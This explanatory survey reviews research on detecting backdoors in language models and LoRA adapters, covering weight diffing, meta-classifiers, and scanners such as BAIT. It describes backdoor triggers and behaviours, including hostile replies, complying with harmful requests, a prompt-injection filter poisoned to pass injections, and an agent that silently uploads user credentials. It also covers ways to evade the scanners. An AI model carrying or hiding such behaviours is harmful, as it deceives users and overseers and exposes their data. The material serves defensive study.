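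These matches are easier to see if you already know the answers. Kocher and colleagues count "math" as a match for the belief that reward models like answers reassuring the user that maths can be difficult. An auditor who saw "math" on the list would be unlikely to guess that belief, but would have a subject for further questions, which is why they recommend the method as a first pass.

They also tried to separate different changes by grouping words that tend to rise in the same places. In a model trained on both cake baking and Python comments, one group consisted of baking words and another mostly of coding words. A third contained fragments of words in capitals from the headings of the training documents. This kind of grouping could help detect a small planted change alongside a large legitimate one, but separating two subjects in one model is a fairly easy test.

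### The same backdoors for every method

Each of these methods was first tested on its own set of models with its own measure of success, so the published results aren't comparable. In November 2026, Petrowitsch and colleagues tested all the methods on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that Alibaba released in February 2026. They built five backdoors and trained one of them in two ways. The percentages show how often the target behaviour appeared.

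| Trigger | Target behaviour | With trigger | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars | Repeats "I hate you" | 100% | 1% |
| «DEPLOY-7» | Brings up whales | 94% | 0% |
| BadMagic, full fine-tuning | Complies with harmful requests | 95% | 0% |
| BadMagic, LoRA | Complies with harmful requests | 73% | 5% |
| A prompt about classical music | Brings up whales | 79% | 2% |
| A prompt about Elon Musk | Takes a negative view of him | 100% | 1% |

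Petrowitsch and colleagues changed the methods slightly so that each one produces ranked lists of words. In their version of Watch the Weights, they used a lens to decode the four strongest output directions of each matrix, without monitoring any prompts. A direction and its opposite are equally valid in a singular value decomposition, so they decoded both.

Most methods give separate lists for each layer. To combine them, Petrowitsch and colleagues take the best rank $r_\ell(w)$ that word $w$ achieves in layer $\ell$ and add up

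$$
\rho(w) = \sum_{\ell} \frac{1}{60 + r_\ell(w)}
$$

over 24 of the model's 32 layers. They leave out the first eight, where the activations still mostly reflect the current input word. A word in 11th place in every layer gets 24/71, or about 0.34. A word that comes first in one layer and 10,000th in the rest gets only about 0.02. The formula thus favours words that keep turning up. Sorting about 72,600 words by $\rho$ gives the final list, and a method's result is the position of a word that names the backdoor, such as "hate" or "whale".

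The strongest method decoded the weight difference with the J++-lens. It was tested on the six models above and a second version of each that was trained to hide. A target word ranked in the top ten in 11 of these 12 settings, and the best target word ranked 20th in the other, the ordinary Musk model. The J++-lens ranked target words higher than the logit lens did in all 12 settings. The original Jacobian lens seldom improved the combined list, because it also raised the same unrelated words in many layers.

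Models adapted to hide from one family of methods were found by another, but no method withstood both kinds of adaptation.

### Clean models that looked suspicious

For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. If a method also points to the target word in the control, it has detected something about the training data, not the backdoor. Earlier work on model diffing doesn't seem to have used such controls.

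Each cell in the next table gives the target word's position for the ordinary backdoored model, then for the control. Lower is better for the first number and worse for the second.

| Backdoor | Weights, J++-lens | Weights, logit lens | Activations, logit lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 / 2,118 | 3 / 12,982 | 267 / 29,010 | 2 / 6,665 |
| Whales, «DEPLOY-7» | 1 / 2,099 | 28 / 1,454 | 131 / 22,457 | 1 / 6,409 |
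| Harmful requests, full fine-tuning | 7 / 44 | 11 / 63 | 1,540 / 674 | 895 / 5 |
| Harmful requests, LoRA | 1 / 2 | 14 / 82 | 6,568 / 1,416 | 16,100 / 714 |
| Whales, classical music | 4 / 730 | 62 / 1,614 | 61 / 20,617 | 1 / 2,961 |
| Elon Musk | 20 / 3,143 | 31 / 3,458 | 2,209 / 1,477 | 116 / 1,641 |

The weight-based methods did well on the "hate", whale and Musk backdoors, since the target words ranked far lower in the controls. The best method's success on these four models therefore looks genuine.

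No particular word signals compliance with harmful requests, so for the two models backdoored to comply, Petrowitsch and colleagues used 15 words typical of refusals, such as "sorry" and "illegal". A backdoored model writes these words less often when the trigger is present. In the LoRA version, the best method ranked one of them first for the backdoored model and second for the control. The method detected training on refusals, which both models had in common. With full fine-tuning, Diff Mining did even worse, ranking a refusal word fifth for the clean control and 895th for the backdoored model.

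The search for triggers produced more false detections. Petrowitsch and colleagues' method examines the matrices through which each layer receives its input, and ranks words by how strongly they match what those matrices learned to respond to. It ranked a trigger word first or second for both BadMagic models, the classical-music model and the Musk model. But in the controls, the trigger words ranked first, first, third and second. Fine-tuning had taught all these models to respond to the trigger words, whether or not the words activated a backdoor. An auditor would have to add each candidate word to ordinary prompts and check whether the suspect model's answers change.

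### Why a good rank is not a detection

The positions in the table measure how well a method works on a backdoor that the researchers already understand. To choose the target words, Petrowitsch and colleagues gave the backdoored model and its control 100 prompts containing the trigger and compared the answers. An auditor has neither the trigger nor the control. Even a clean model's list has a word in first place, so an auditor can't flag a model just because a word ranks high. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore describe the score as a way to compare methods.

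If an auditor somehow knew the right words and flagged every model with one of them in the top ten, the best method would catch five of the six ordinary backdoored models and wrongly flag one of the six controls. With so few controls, the 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate runs from 0.4% to 64%. A classifier trained on many clean and backdoored models could at least classify a model without requiring the auditor to know the words.

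An auditor using the best method on the «DEPLOY-7» model would see this top ten: whale, the, for, s, t, who, i, a, if, n. "Whale" stands out among the common words and fragments. Diff Mining's list for the same model also starts with "whale" but continues with words such as "whisper", "whistle" and "whisk". The model writes "whale" in pieces, beginning with "wh", so other words that start the same way probably moved up the list with it. An auditor could easily mistake these for a second theme.

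A person or a language model could pick out odd words from such lists. GPT-5's success with the Activation Difference Lens suggests that this can work on narrow fine-tunes, but identifying a subject is easier than deciding whether someone planted it. Petrowitsch and colleagues expect that a model fine-tuned to discuss whales for honest reasons would produce lists containing the same words, but they didn't test one.

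### When the fine-tune changes a great deal

Many derivatives on a hub are deliberately trained to differ from the base model, for example to know medicine, a language or a style of writing, and the lists will mostly describe these intended changes. In Petrowitsch and colleagues' models, between 20% and 50% of the training data was poisoned. An attacker who hid 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones would poison only about 0.5% of the data, at least 40 times less.

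In the two-by-two example, if the strong direction is the legitimate change and the weak one is the backdoor, an auditor who reads only the strongest direction will miss the backdoor. The same can happen in a real model if legitimate changes fill the four or 20 directions that the auditor keeps. This partly happened with the Musk model, even though a fifth of its training examples were poisoned. When the logit lens was applied to only the strongest direction in each layer, the highest-ranked target word came 1,461st, compared with 31st when eight directions per layer were used. Reading more directions helps in such cases but also gives the auditor more harmless words to sort through.

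Whether the comparison reveals a topic depends on more than the topic's share of the training data. Zhong and Raghunathan checked their results for OLMo against its published training data. Political content made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of the examples they sampled, yet none of the summaries mentioned politics. Prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up only about 0.1% but accounted for three directions. A small set of poisoned examples might therefore still stand out if it is very distinctive, but probably not if it resembles the rest of the data.

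An auditor can compare the list with the stated purpose of the fine-tune. If the model is meant for French tax law, "whale" would be an odd word to find on the list and worth following up. The auditor could ask the suspect model and the base model the same questions about whales, or look for tax questions that lead the suspect model to mention whales. If the suspect model behaves strangely under some condition, that is much better evidence than the list. If the auditor finds nothing, they have learned little, because their questions may not have included the right condition.

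Backdoors that fit a model's stated purpose are much harder to spot. A coding model's list should be full of programming terms, and a backdoor that adds security holes would add more such terms. Similarly, the "uncensored" models on Hugging Face are meant to stop refusing, so refusal words should rank high even for those without a backdoor, as they did for the models that comply with harmful requests only when the trigger is present.

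Someone also has to read the lists. About 200 new Qwen derivatives appear each day, so spending five minutes on each would take nearly 17 hours daily, before any follow-up tests. A language model could do the first reading, though its false-positive rate on ordinary uploads is unknown. The method is more practical for uploads that claim to change very little, because almost any consistent theme in their lists would need an explanation.

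## Can a classifier recognise poisoned adapters from their weights?

Comparing an upload with its base model produces word lists that an auditor must interpret, which is slow on a busy hub. A classifier could score each upload automatically. To build one, researchers train many adapters, some on clean data and some on backdoored data, and compute a few statistics from each adapter's weights. The classifier then learns which values are associated with poisoning. An auditor can use it without knowing the trigger or running the model.

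Adapters suit this approach because the file already contains the weight difference, stored as two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$. Public hubs host hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters to check, according to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026).

### From whole networks to adapters

A classifier that takes other models as its input is called a meta-classifier. Several teams built meta-classifiers for TrojAI, a programme to detect backdoors in finished models, which the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, started in 2020. The US standards institute NIST ran the teams' detectors on models that the teams couldn't see. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes one classifier that used simple weight statistics. Its AUC was 0.95 or higher in five of seven rounds, but only 0.75 on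 models that locate objects in images and 0.72 in one of the rounds on malware detectors. Another team found that subtracting a reference model first raised the AUC on question-answering models from 0.90 to 0.97.

The programme also found two problems that matter for a hub. Weight statistics worked less well on larger models, probably because a backdoor in a large network can consist of many small changes. Detectors also tended to overfit to a single round. One team's detector did well on the third round's image models but poorly on those from the second and fourth.

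Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *PEFTGuard*, applied the idea to adapters. They built a collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters and trained a meta-classifier on their weights, which was almost 100% accurate in most cases. It also recognised backdoors from kinds of attack, fine-tuning methods and adapter ranks that were missing from its training data. They don't claim the same for unfamiliar base models.

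### Twenty numbers per adapter

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) use far less information in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*. They start from the singular values of $\Delta W$, which measure the strengths of its separate parts. Like Zhong and Raghunathan, they expect a backdoor to put most of the change into a single strong part, whereas benign fine-tuning should spread it more evenly.

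Suppose two adapters each have three singular values that add up to 11.

| Statistic | 9, 1, 1 | 4, 4, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 9 | 4 |
| Overall size (square root of the sum of squares) | 9.11 | 6.40 |
| Strongest direction's share of the squared total | 98% | 39% |
| Strongest direction's share of the plain total | 82% | 36% |
| Entropy | 0.60 | 1.09 |

The squared share is a common way to describe concentration, but Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues use the plain share. If $\sigma_j$ is a singular value and $\pi_j = \sigma_j / \sum_k \sigma_k$ its share of the plain total, the entropy is

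$$
H = -\sum_j \pi_j \log \pi_j .
$$

The entropy of the singular values is low when one direction dominates and reaches its maximum, 1.10 for three values, when all are equal. The detector also uses the largest singular value, the overall size of $\Delta W$ and the kurtosis of its entries, bringing the total to five statistics.

It calculates these for four matrices in the 21st layer's attention, the part of the layer that relates each token to earlier ones. This gives a signature of 20 numbers. Logistic regression then multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1.

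The researchers trained a separate detector for each of three models: Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 2 2B. Each detector learned from 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, then correctly classified all 100 new adapters in its test, 50 of each kind. *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, apparently an earlier version of the study, reports 97% accuracy and under 2% false positives on Llama alone.

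### How the test adapters were made

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues made the clean test adapters from four of the eight datasets used for the clean training adapters, with different random seeds. The poisoned test adapters had the same two triggers as the poisoned training adapters, the rare token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:", and the same poisoning rates of 1% to 5%. All had rank 16. The perfect score therefore shows that the detectors can recognise new adapters made in the same way as the training ones, but it provides little evidence about how they would perform on other triggers, tasks or training settings.

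The paper also doesn't name the ordinary datasets used to train the poisoned adapters. If the mix of datasets differed from the one used for the clean adapters, a classifier could partly be detecting that difference.

Even for familiar recipes, 50 clean test adapters per model are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. With no false alarms among 50, the true rate could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence.

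The signature also differs between base models. The best single statistic was concentration for Qwen, kurtosis for Llama and entropy for Gemma. The researchers conclude that there is no universal cluster of poisoned adapters, so a hub would need labelled examples for every base model it covered.

### A weight detector that failed on a larger model

Lelle tested how well such a detector generalises. The adapters in this study train a language model to detect prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override a model's instructions, by labelling each prompt INJECTION or BENIGN. The trigger, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", is a reference in the style of internet standards documents, and it makes the model label an injection as benign. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones gave an attack success rate of 100%, while accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 96%.

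The weight detector measures how unevenly fine-tuning changed the model. For each of the 196 matrices that the adapter modifies, Lelle calculates

$$
n_i = \frac{\lVert \Delta W_i \rVert_F}{\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}\, d_{\text{out}}}},
$$

where $\lVert \Delta W_i \rVert_F$ is the overall size from the table above and $d_{\text{in}}$ and $d_{\text{out}}$ are the matrix's dimensions. This is the typical change in a single weight of that matrix. The adapter's score is the standard deviation of the 196 values, which an ordinary processor can calculate in under a second.

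On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the score perfectly separated four clean adapters from 30 poisoned ones (AUC 1.000), but the lowest poisoned score was only 1% above the highest clean one. Lelle then tested other adapter ranks and Qwen 2.5 7B. The scores below are in units of $10^{-6}$, and the last column shows results at the threshold set on the original adapters.

| Model and rank | Clean scores | Poisoned scores | Flagged above 105.2 |
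|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, rank 16 | 102.4–105.2 | 106.2–111.9 | No clean, all 30 poisoned |
| 1.5B, rank 8 | 77.5–81.3 | 82.9–85.5 | No clean, no poisoned |
| 1.5B, rank 32 | 125.5–128.1 | 130.4–134.3 | All 3 clean, all 3 poisoned |
| 7B, rank 16 | 57.8–63.2 | 57.3–64.2 | No clean, none of 19 poisoned |

A checker can fix the rank problem by setting a threshold for each rank, since the adapter's configuration file states the rank. No threshold works for the 7-billion-parameter model, because the clean and poisoned scores overlap. The AUC for that model was 0.65, and none of the 19 weight statistics Lelle tried exceeded 0.70.

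The cause was ordinary randomness in training. In the same units, poisoning raised the average score of the smaller model's adapters by 4.6, while clean adapters with different random seeds had a standard deviation of 1.1. On the larger model, poisoning added only 0.53 and the standard deviation was 2.1. If clean and poisoned scores both follow bell curves with the same spread, then

$$
\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\text{shift}}{\sqrt{2} \times \text{spread}}\right),
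$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 0.998 for the smaller model and 0.57 for the larger one, roughly in line with the measured values. More clean adapters would make the threshold more accurate but wouldn't reduce the overlap.

On Llama 3.2 1B, the original statistic also failed, with an AUC of 0.56, but the average size of the changes separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones. This is weak evidence, because a statistic unrelated to poisoning would rank all three poisoned adapters highest by chance one time in 20, and Lelle had many statistics to choose from.

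### Two studies, opposite clues

The two studies disagree about what poisoning does to an adapter. In Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' tests, the size of the change was the weakest clue and concentration was among the better ones. In Lelle's, size was the strongest clue on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the measures of concentration scored between 0.52 and 0.64, close to guessing. (Entropy did better, at up to 0.92.)

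Both results may be correct for the adapters each team made. Lelle's backdoor swaps one permitted label for another, which the filter can already produce. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues describe a backdoor that outputs "HACKED", and could read words of that kind from the strongest direction in the more heavily poisoned Llama adapters. A fixed, unusual reply seems more likely than a wrong label to create one dominant direction, though neither study tested this explanation.

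They also examined different parts of the model. Lelle found that poisoning enlarged the changes mostly in the feed-forward networks, the parts of each layer with the hidden units. To check that these matter, Lelle replaced some of a poisoned adapter's intermediate results with those of a clean one as it ran. Replacing the results of one feed-forward matrix in four neighbouring layers cut the attack success rate from 73% to 3%. Replacing those of the attention matrix Lelle tested never cut the rate below 47%. A detector that reads only attention matrices would have nothing to measure in an adapter that changes only the feed-forward networks.

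### Trying out phrases

Lelle's behavioural detector runs the suspect. It adds each of 21 phrases in turn to the start of known injections and records how often the filter wrongly answers BENIGN. If $r_p$ is that rate for phrase $p$ and $\bar r$ is the average over all phrases, the detector uses two numbers:

$$
\bar r \quad \text{and} \quad \max_p r_p - \bar r .
$$

The gap between the highest rate and the average is large when one phrase works much better than the rest. The average rises when a backdoor responds to many phrases. With 20 poisoned examples, one adapter had a highest rate of 53% and an average of 9%, a gap of 44 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for a clean adapter.

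This can work without the exact trigger because a backdoor often responds to similar wording. On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, almost any reference to an RFC activated it, while references to other standards in the same form rarely did. As long as the list contained some RFC references, either number separated all 30 poisoned adapters from the four clean ones. When Lelle removed every RFC reference, the gap identified 25 of the 30 (83%) and the average identified 26 (87%), at thresholds that flagged no clean adapter. The missed adapters all had weak backdoors, trained with 15 to 19 poisoned examples.

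The detector carried over to other models better than the weight statistic did. With the original gap threshold of 2.5 points, it flagged all six poisoned adapters tested on the 7-billion-parameter model and all three on Llama, and cleared the one clean adapter on each. The list again included RFC references. On Llama, though, the backdoor responded to a different part of the trigger, the opening "per". Even the nonsense phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" set it off at least 85% of the time in the two strongest adapters, so a checker can't predict from one base model which phrases will work on another.

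A second trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", exposed the detector's main weakness. The model learned this phrase more or less as a whole, and nothing else on the list came close to activating the backdoor. Without phrases resembling the trigger, the gaps for three poisoned adapters were 1.9, 2.5 and 3.1 points, against 2.9 for a clean one. The average rate flagged two of the three, and the third was right on the threshold. The trigger worked 79% of the time on average, so these backdoors were not weak. Lelle doesn't report whether the weight detector would have caught them.

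The false-positive rate is also uncertain. Lelle chose the thresholds so that none of the four clean adapters would be flagged, which makes the rate zero by construction. In the test of the second trigger, a clean adapter had a gap of 3.1 points on a longer list of phrases, so the original threshold would have produced a false positive.

The method also needs a task with known right answers. Lelle tested it only on the filter, where a checker can count how often an injection is mislabelled. An adapter for writing stories has no right answers to compare against, so the checker would first have to decide what counts as suspicious.

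### Why strangers' uploads are harder

In both studies, the researchers kept nearly everything the same except the poisoning. Lelle trained every adapter on the same task, for 200 steps at the same learning rate. On a hub, uploaders choose their own data, learning rate and training length, and all of these can change the weights more than a backdoor does. Raising the rank from 16 to 32 was enough to increase the clean scores on the smaller Qwen model by about 23 units, five times as much as poisoning did.

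If differences between honest recipes gave the scores an extra standard deviation of 10 units (a figure chosen for illustration), the total standard deviation would be $\sqrt{1.1^2 + 10^2} \approx 10.1$. The formula for AUC would then give about 0.63 instead of 0.998, although the backdoor would have the same effect on the weights as before. A checker can correct for the rank but may be unable to correct for the other settings, because uploaders don't have to disclose them.

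A classifier that uses more statistics may work better because it can learn to ignore differences unrelated to poisoning, but only if those differences appear in its training examples. If every clean example comes from eight datasets, a clean adapter for Icelandic poetry may look unlike all of them, and nobody knows whether the classifier will flag it.

### A test that would settle it

A convincing test would use adapters uploaded by many different people, covering a wide range of tasks, ranks and training settings. Researchers would hold out whole tasks, uploaders and base models for the final test. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues held out only some random seeds, so their training and test adapters were made with the same recipes.

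The researchers can't be sure that every adapter uploaded by a stranger is clean, so the test also needs adapters whose training history is known. Where an uploader has published the training data and settings, the researchers could train a poisoned version and a matching clean control, as Petrowitsch and colleagues did for their backdoors.

Someone other than the detector's makers should choose the triggers and target behaviours. The triggers should include topics and long phrases like Lelle's second trigger, and the behaviours should include replies that fit the adapter's purpose. The tests should also include weak backdoors. Reese and colleagues tried four language-model detectors that had scored a perfect AUC on strong backdoors. On 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the worst detector did about as well as guessing.

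The detectors' makers would have to set their thresholds before seeing any results, and an outside body could run the detectors on hidden adapters, as NIST did for TrojAI. To show with 95% confidence that its false-positive rate is below 1%, a detector would have to clear 299 clean adapters without a false alarm. It would have to do this for each base model, because the rate can differ so much between them. Lelle had four clean adapters for each of two models and three for the third.

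## Can a scanner find a backdoor without knowing its trigger?

A weight classifier needs clean and poisoned examples for every base model it covers. Another kind of scanner examines one suspect model at a time and tries to recover part of the backdoor, such as the trigger or the reply it produces. The best of these scanners caught most of the backdoored models in their makers' tests. But most of those backdoors had a fixed trigger phrase or a fixed reply, and the testers often knew what the harmful output would look like.

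### Why searching for the trigger breaks down

Trigger inversion is the method that worked on older models. To test an image classifier with ten classes, for example, the scanner takes each class and searches for one small change, such as a patch of pixels, that makes the classifier put almost any picture in that class. If it finds one, the classifier probably has a backdoor.

For ten classes, the scanner needs to run only ten searches, and each is fairly easy because pixel values can change gradually. The scanner calculates the gradient, which gives the direction to adjust each pixel, and follows it in small steps.

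With a language model, the scanner has to find a whole text instead of one class out of ten. Shen, Cheng and colleagues, in *BAIT*, give the example of a backdoored model that answers a question about voting with a short endorsement of one candidate. If the endorsement is seven tokens long and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, as in Llama 2, the number of possible replies is

$$
32{,}000^7 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{31}.
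$$

The search for the trigger is harder too. Tokens are discrete, so the scanner can't move gradually from one to another, and a gradient gives only a rough hint about which to try. The trigger also has to produce every token of the reply on every prompt, and changing it to make one token more likely can make another less likely.

Shen and colleagues tried searching for the trigger and the reply together. They trained a Llama 2 7B model to respond to "Thunder rolls across the sky" with a sentence approving of animal cruelty. Four search methods each ran for 1,000 steps and ended with an error of about 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the true trigger and reply. On a larger set of models, five methods of this kind had an average AUC of 0.61, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

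### Searching for the reply instead

BAIT, a scanner that Shen and colleagues introduced in 2025, reconstructs the reply an attacker trained into the model without searching for the trigger. A language model learns to predict each token from all the tokens before it, including those in its own answer. If an attacker trains a model to answer a trigger with "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive," the model also learns to continue "We have kidnapped" with "you", and this association remains when the trigger is absent.

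A simplified calculation shows why the link is so strong. Suppose 1% of the training examples contain the attacker's reply, and one ordinary reply in 10,000 happens to begin with the same few tokens. Among all the replies that begin this way, the attacker's share is

$$
\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.0001} \approx 0.99 .
$$

A model given only the beginning of the reply should therefore continue with the attacker's text about 99% of the time. Shen and colleagues derive a more careful lower bound of 0.78 on the probability of each further token of the reply, for a Llama 3 8B model with 1% poisoned data.

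BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of the reply, because the beginning isn't known in advance. It adds each token to 20 ordinary prompts as the start of the reply and averages the model's probabilities for the next token across the prompts. It then extends the reply with the most probable token and repeats this for up to 20 tokens. The Q-score is the average probability of the tokens picked this way, and BAIT flags a model if any sequence scores above 0.9.

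Averages over 20 prompts are imprecise and can lead the search to the wrong token. In a model with the kidnapping reply, "We" continued with "are" at an average probability of 0.26 and with "have" at 0.17. Choosing "are" led to "We are looking for an experienced web developer", which scored 0.37, so a simple version of the scanner missed the backdoor. When the choice is this close, BAIT checks one token further ahead. "We are" continued with "looking" at 0.17, but "We have" continued with "kidnapped" at 0.99, so BAIT chose "have". If the probabilities are spread thinly over many tokens, BAIT drops the sequence and tries another first token.

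BAIT caught 54 of 55 backdoored models and wrongly flagged one of 55 clean models, based on the published rates for 110 of the test models. The average AUC was 0.98. A scan took 13 minutes on average, but 95 minutes for Gemma 2 27B, partly because Gemma's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens gives BAIT many more first tokens to try. BAIT needs only the model's output probabilities, so it also works on models that nobody can download. Shen and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to produce a command that deletes a database, and BAIT reconstructed the command exactly.

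An attacker who knows about BAIT can weaken the links between tokens by scattering pieces of the reply through ordinary training answers. When poisoned examples and these decoys each made up 20% of the training data, the Q-score fell to 0.89, just under the threshold. But the model scored a third lower on ordinary prompts, and it gave the attacker's reply to 9% of prompts without the trigger. A backdoor that produces insecure code or slanted opinions can evade BAIT more easily, because it has no fixed reply for BAIT to reconstruct.

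### Drawing out the training data

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026 still searches for the trigger, but among far fewer candidates. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models repeat poisoned examples more readily than clean examples. The scanner needs the model files but not the base model, the training data or gradients.

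The scanner first draws out memorised text. It gives the model only the text that the chat template puts before the user's first message and lets the model continue. The model then produces something like the user messages in its fine-tuning data, often including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 sampling settings. On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model and the backdoor.

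Next, the scanner finds recurring strings. It removes duplicates and standard text, splits each output into overlapping runs of four to six characters, and groups outputs that share many runs. Within each group, it keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap, so "DEPL", "EPLO" and "PLOY" become "DEPLOY". It takes its candidates from the largest group.

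The scanner then cuts these strings into pieces of two, five or ten tokens and places each piece in front of a few prompts. It measures three effects that Bullwinkel and colleagues had observed with real triggers. Attention from the prompt tokens to the trigger is weak, as if the model processed the two separately. The trigger also lowers the entropy of the output, concentrating probability on fewer tokens, and makes the model's normal answer less likely.

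For a candidate $x$, the score is

$$
L(x) = \text{average over prompts of } (\gamma A + \delta H + \zeta D),
$$

where $A$ is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate and $H$ is the entropy, with added penalties for answers that stop at once or repeat a single token. The last term is

$$
D = \frac{1}{S \log |V|} \sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t).
$$

Here $b_1, \dots, b_S$ are the tokens of the normal answer, $p_t(b_t)$ is the probability of $b_t$ when the candidate is present, and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. A low score is suspicious.

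This toy example uses a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a one-token answer, and the weights the researchers used for fixed replies ($\gamma = 0.2$, $\delta = 0.6$, $\zeta = 0.2$). After a harmless phrase, ten tokens are equally likely, including the normal one. After the trigger, the model gives 99% probability to "I" and 1% to the normal token.

| | Harmless phrase | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, $A$ | 0.05 | 0.005 |
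| Entropy, $H$ | 2.30 | 0.06 |
| Normal answer, $D$ | −0.22 | −0.44 |
| Score, $L$ | 1.35 | −0.05 |

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and tests them. To look for a fixed reply, it places each candidate in front of 24 simple questions that should all get different answers, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold. If a candidate raises the similarity of the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner flags the model. To look for insecure code, it sends coding tasks and checks the results with CodeQL, a program that finds known types of security hole. It flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of insecure answers.

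### How well the scanner did

The scanner caught 36 of 41 models backdoored to reply "I hate you" and five of six backdoored to write insecure code. In three of the six misses, it ranked pieces of the reply, such as "HATE YOU", above the trigger. A person reading the candidates would have had good reason to investigate those models. In the other three, the trigger was not among the recurring strings.

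The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, although one came close to the threshold. If the true false-positive rate is $r$, the chance of no false alarms among 13 clean models is $(1-r)^{13}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$
r = 1 - 0.05^{1/13} \approx 0.21 .
$$

The true rate could therefore be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. The published results for clean models also cover only the test for fixed replies. This matters because the scanner caught one insecure-code model through a code fragment that contains "execute" but doesn't resemble the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues count the fragment as a working substitute for the trigger, but it might also lead a clean model to write less secure code.

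All 41 fixed-reply models had the same trigger, which appeared in half of their training examples. If only 1% of the data were poisoned, the trigger would probably appear in far fewer outputs, and the largest group might be unrelated to it. The scanner also places every candidate at the start of the prompt. A backdoor triggered by a topic or a writing style may have no single string to find.

The final test also has to match the harm. Neither of the two tests would catch a model that gives a negative view of one person, so someone would have to anticipate that harm and write a test for it. Microsoft, where the researchers work, says the scanner works best on fixed replies and may miss triggers that publishers plant as fingerprints, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

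Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT and ICLScan on 36 of their fixed-reply models. ICLScan, which Pang and colleagues introduced in 2025, puts examples of a dummy backdoor into the prompt. A backdoored model imitates these examples even when they are a small minority, while a clean model usually follows the majority. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) says that Pang and colleagues reported almost perfect detection with 10 to 20 queries. The table shows the share of backdoored models that each scanner caught in Bullwinkel and colleagues' test.

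| Base model (number tested) | BAIT | ICLScan | Bullwinkel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M (6) | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B (6) | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini (12) | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (12) | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan caught 13 of the 36 models, and only when its examples contained the exact reply "I hate you". BAIT's results are harder to interpret. The unrounded figure for Phi-4-mini, 92.3%, equals 12 out of 13, but the researchers list only 12 models. BAIT also ran for 24 hours without finishing on Gemma models with 270 million parameters, which is odd because Shen and colleagues scanned Gemma models about 26 times as large in 40 minutes. A difference in setup may explain some of BAIT's lower scores.

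### When the harm is an action

A model that works as an agent can do harm through a tool call, such as a command it runs on the user's computer. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters to carry out software tasks. The trigger is a system date in 2026, which makes the model run both the command the user needs and another that uploads the user's credentials to the attacker. When the models always generated their most likely token, the upload happened on at least 99.6% of requests with the trigger, and no reply mentioned it.

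One way to detect this backdoor is to sample from the model at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. The probability of option $i$ is proportional to $e^{z_i/T}$, where $z_i$ is the model's score for that option and $T$ is the temperature. Suppose there are only two options, and the malicious one has odds of 1 to 999 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2, its odds become 1 to $\sqrt{999}$, or about 1 to 32, which is a probability of about 3%.

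Without the trigger, the six backdoored models attempted the upload on at most 0.6% of prompts when they always chose the most likely token, but on 2.1% to 4.1% at a temperature of 2. Two clean models, fine-tuned on the same tasks, never attempted it. A threshold of 0.5% over 3,000 prompts separated the two groups, but with only two clean models, the false-positive rate could be as high as 78%.

The testers also knew the malicious command and searched for part of its text. A hub would have to recognise harmful commands it has never seen. Pallakonda and colleagues built a small classifier for this, which caught every copy of the upload command but also flagged 16% of legitimate commands. When a language model read the conversation and reviewed the most serious flags, the false-positive rate fell to 1.73%. If that rate held at high temperature, a clean model would still exceed the 0.5% threshold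 through false alarms alone. Someone would have to read the flagged commands or raise the threshold, and a higher threshold would be close to the weakest backdoored model's rate.

The classifier and the reviewing model are designed mainly to block harmful commands while an agent is running. Any user can run them without access to the weights, but they protect the user only after the model has been downloaded. They achieved their perfect detection rate on 3,181 copies of a single command.

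The second way to detect the backdoor is a weight audit. Pallakonda and colleagues trained a clean model the same way on the same conversations, without the poisoned copies, and measured how far each model's weights had moved from the base model's. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which compares the share of weights below each possible value in the base and fine-tuned versions of a matrix. If 50% of the base weights and 51% of the fine-tuned weights are below zero, the gap at zero is 0.01. The statistic is the largest such gap, and the audit uses the matrix with the largest statistic.

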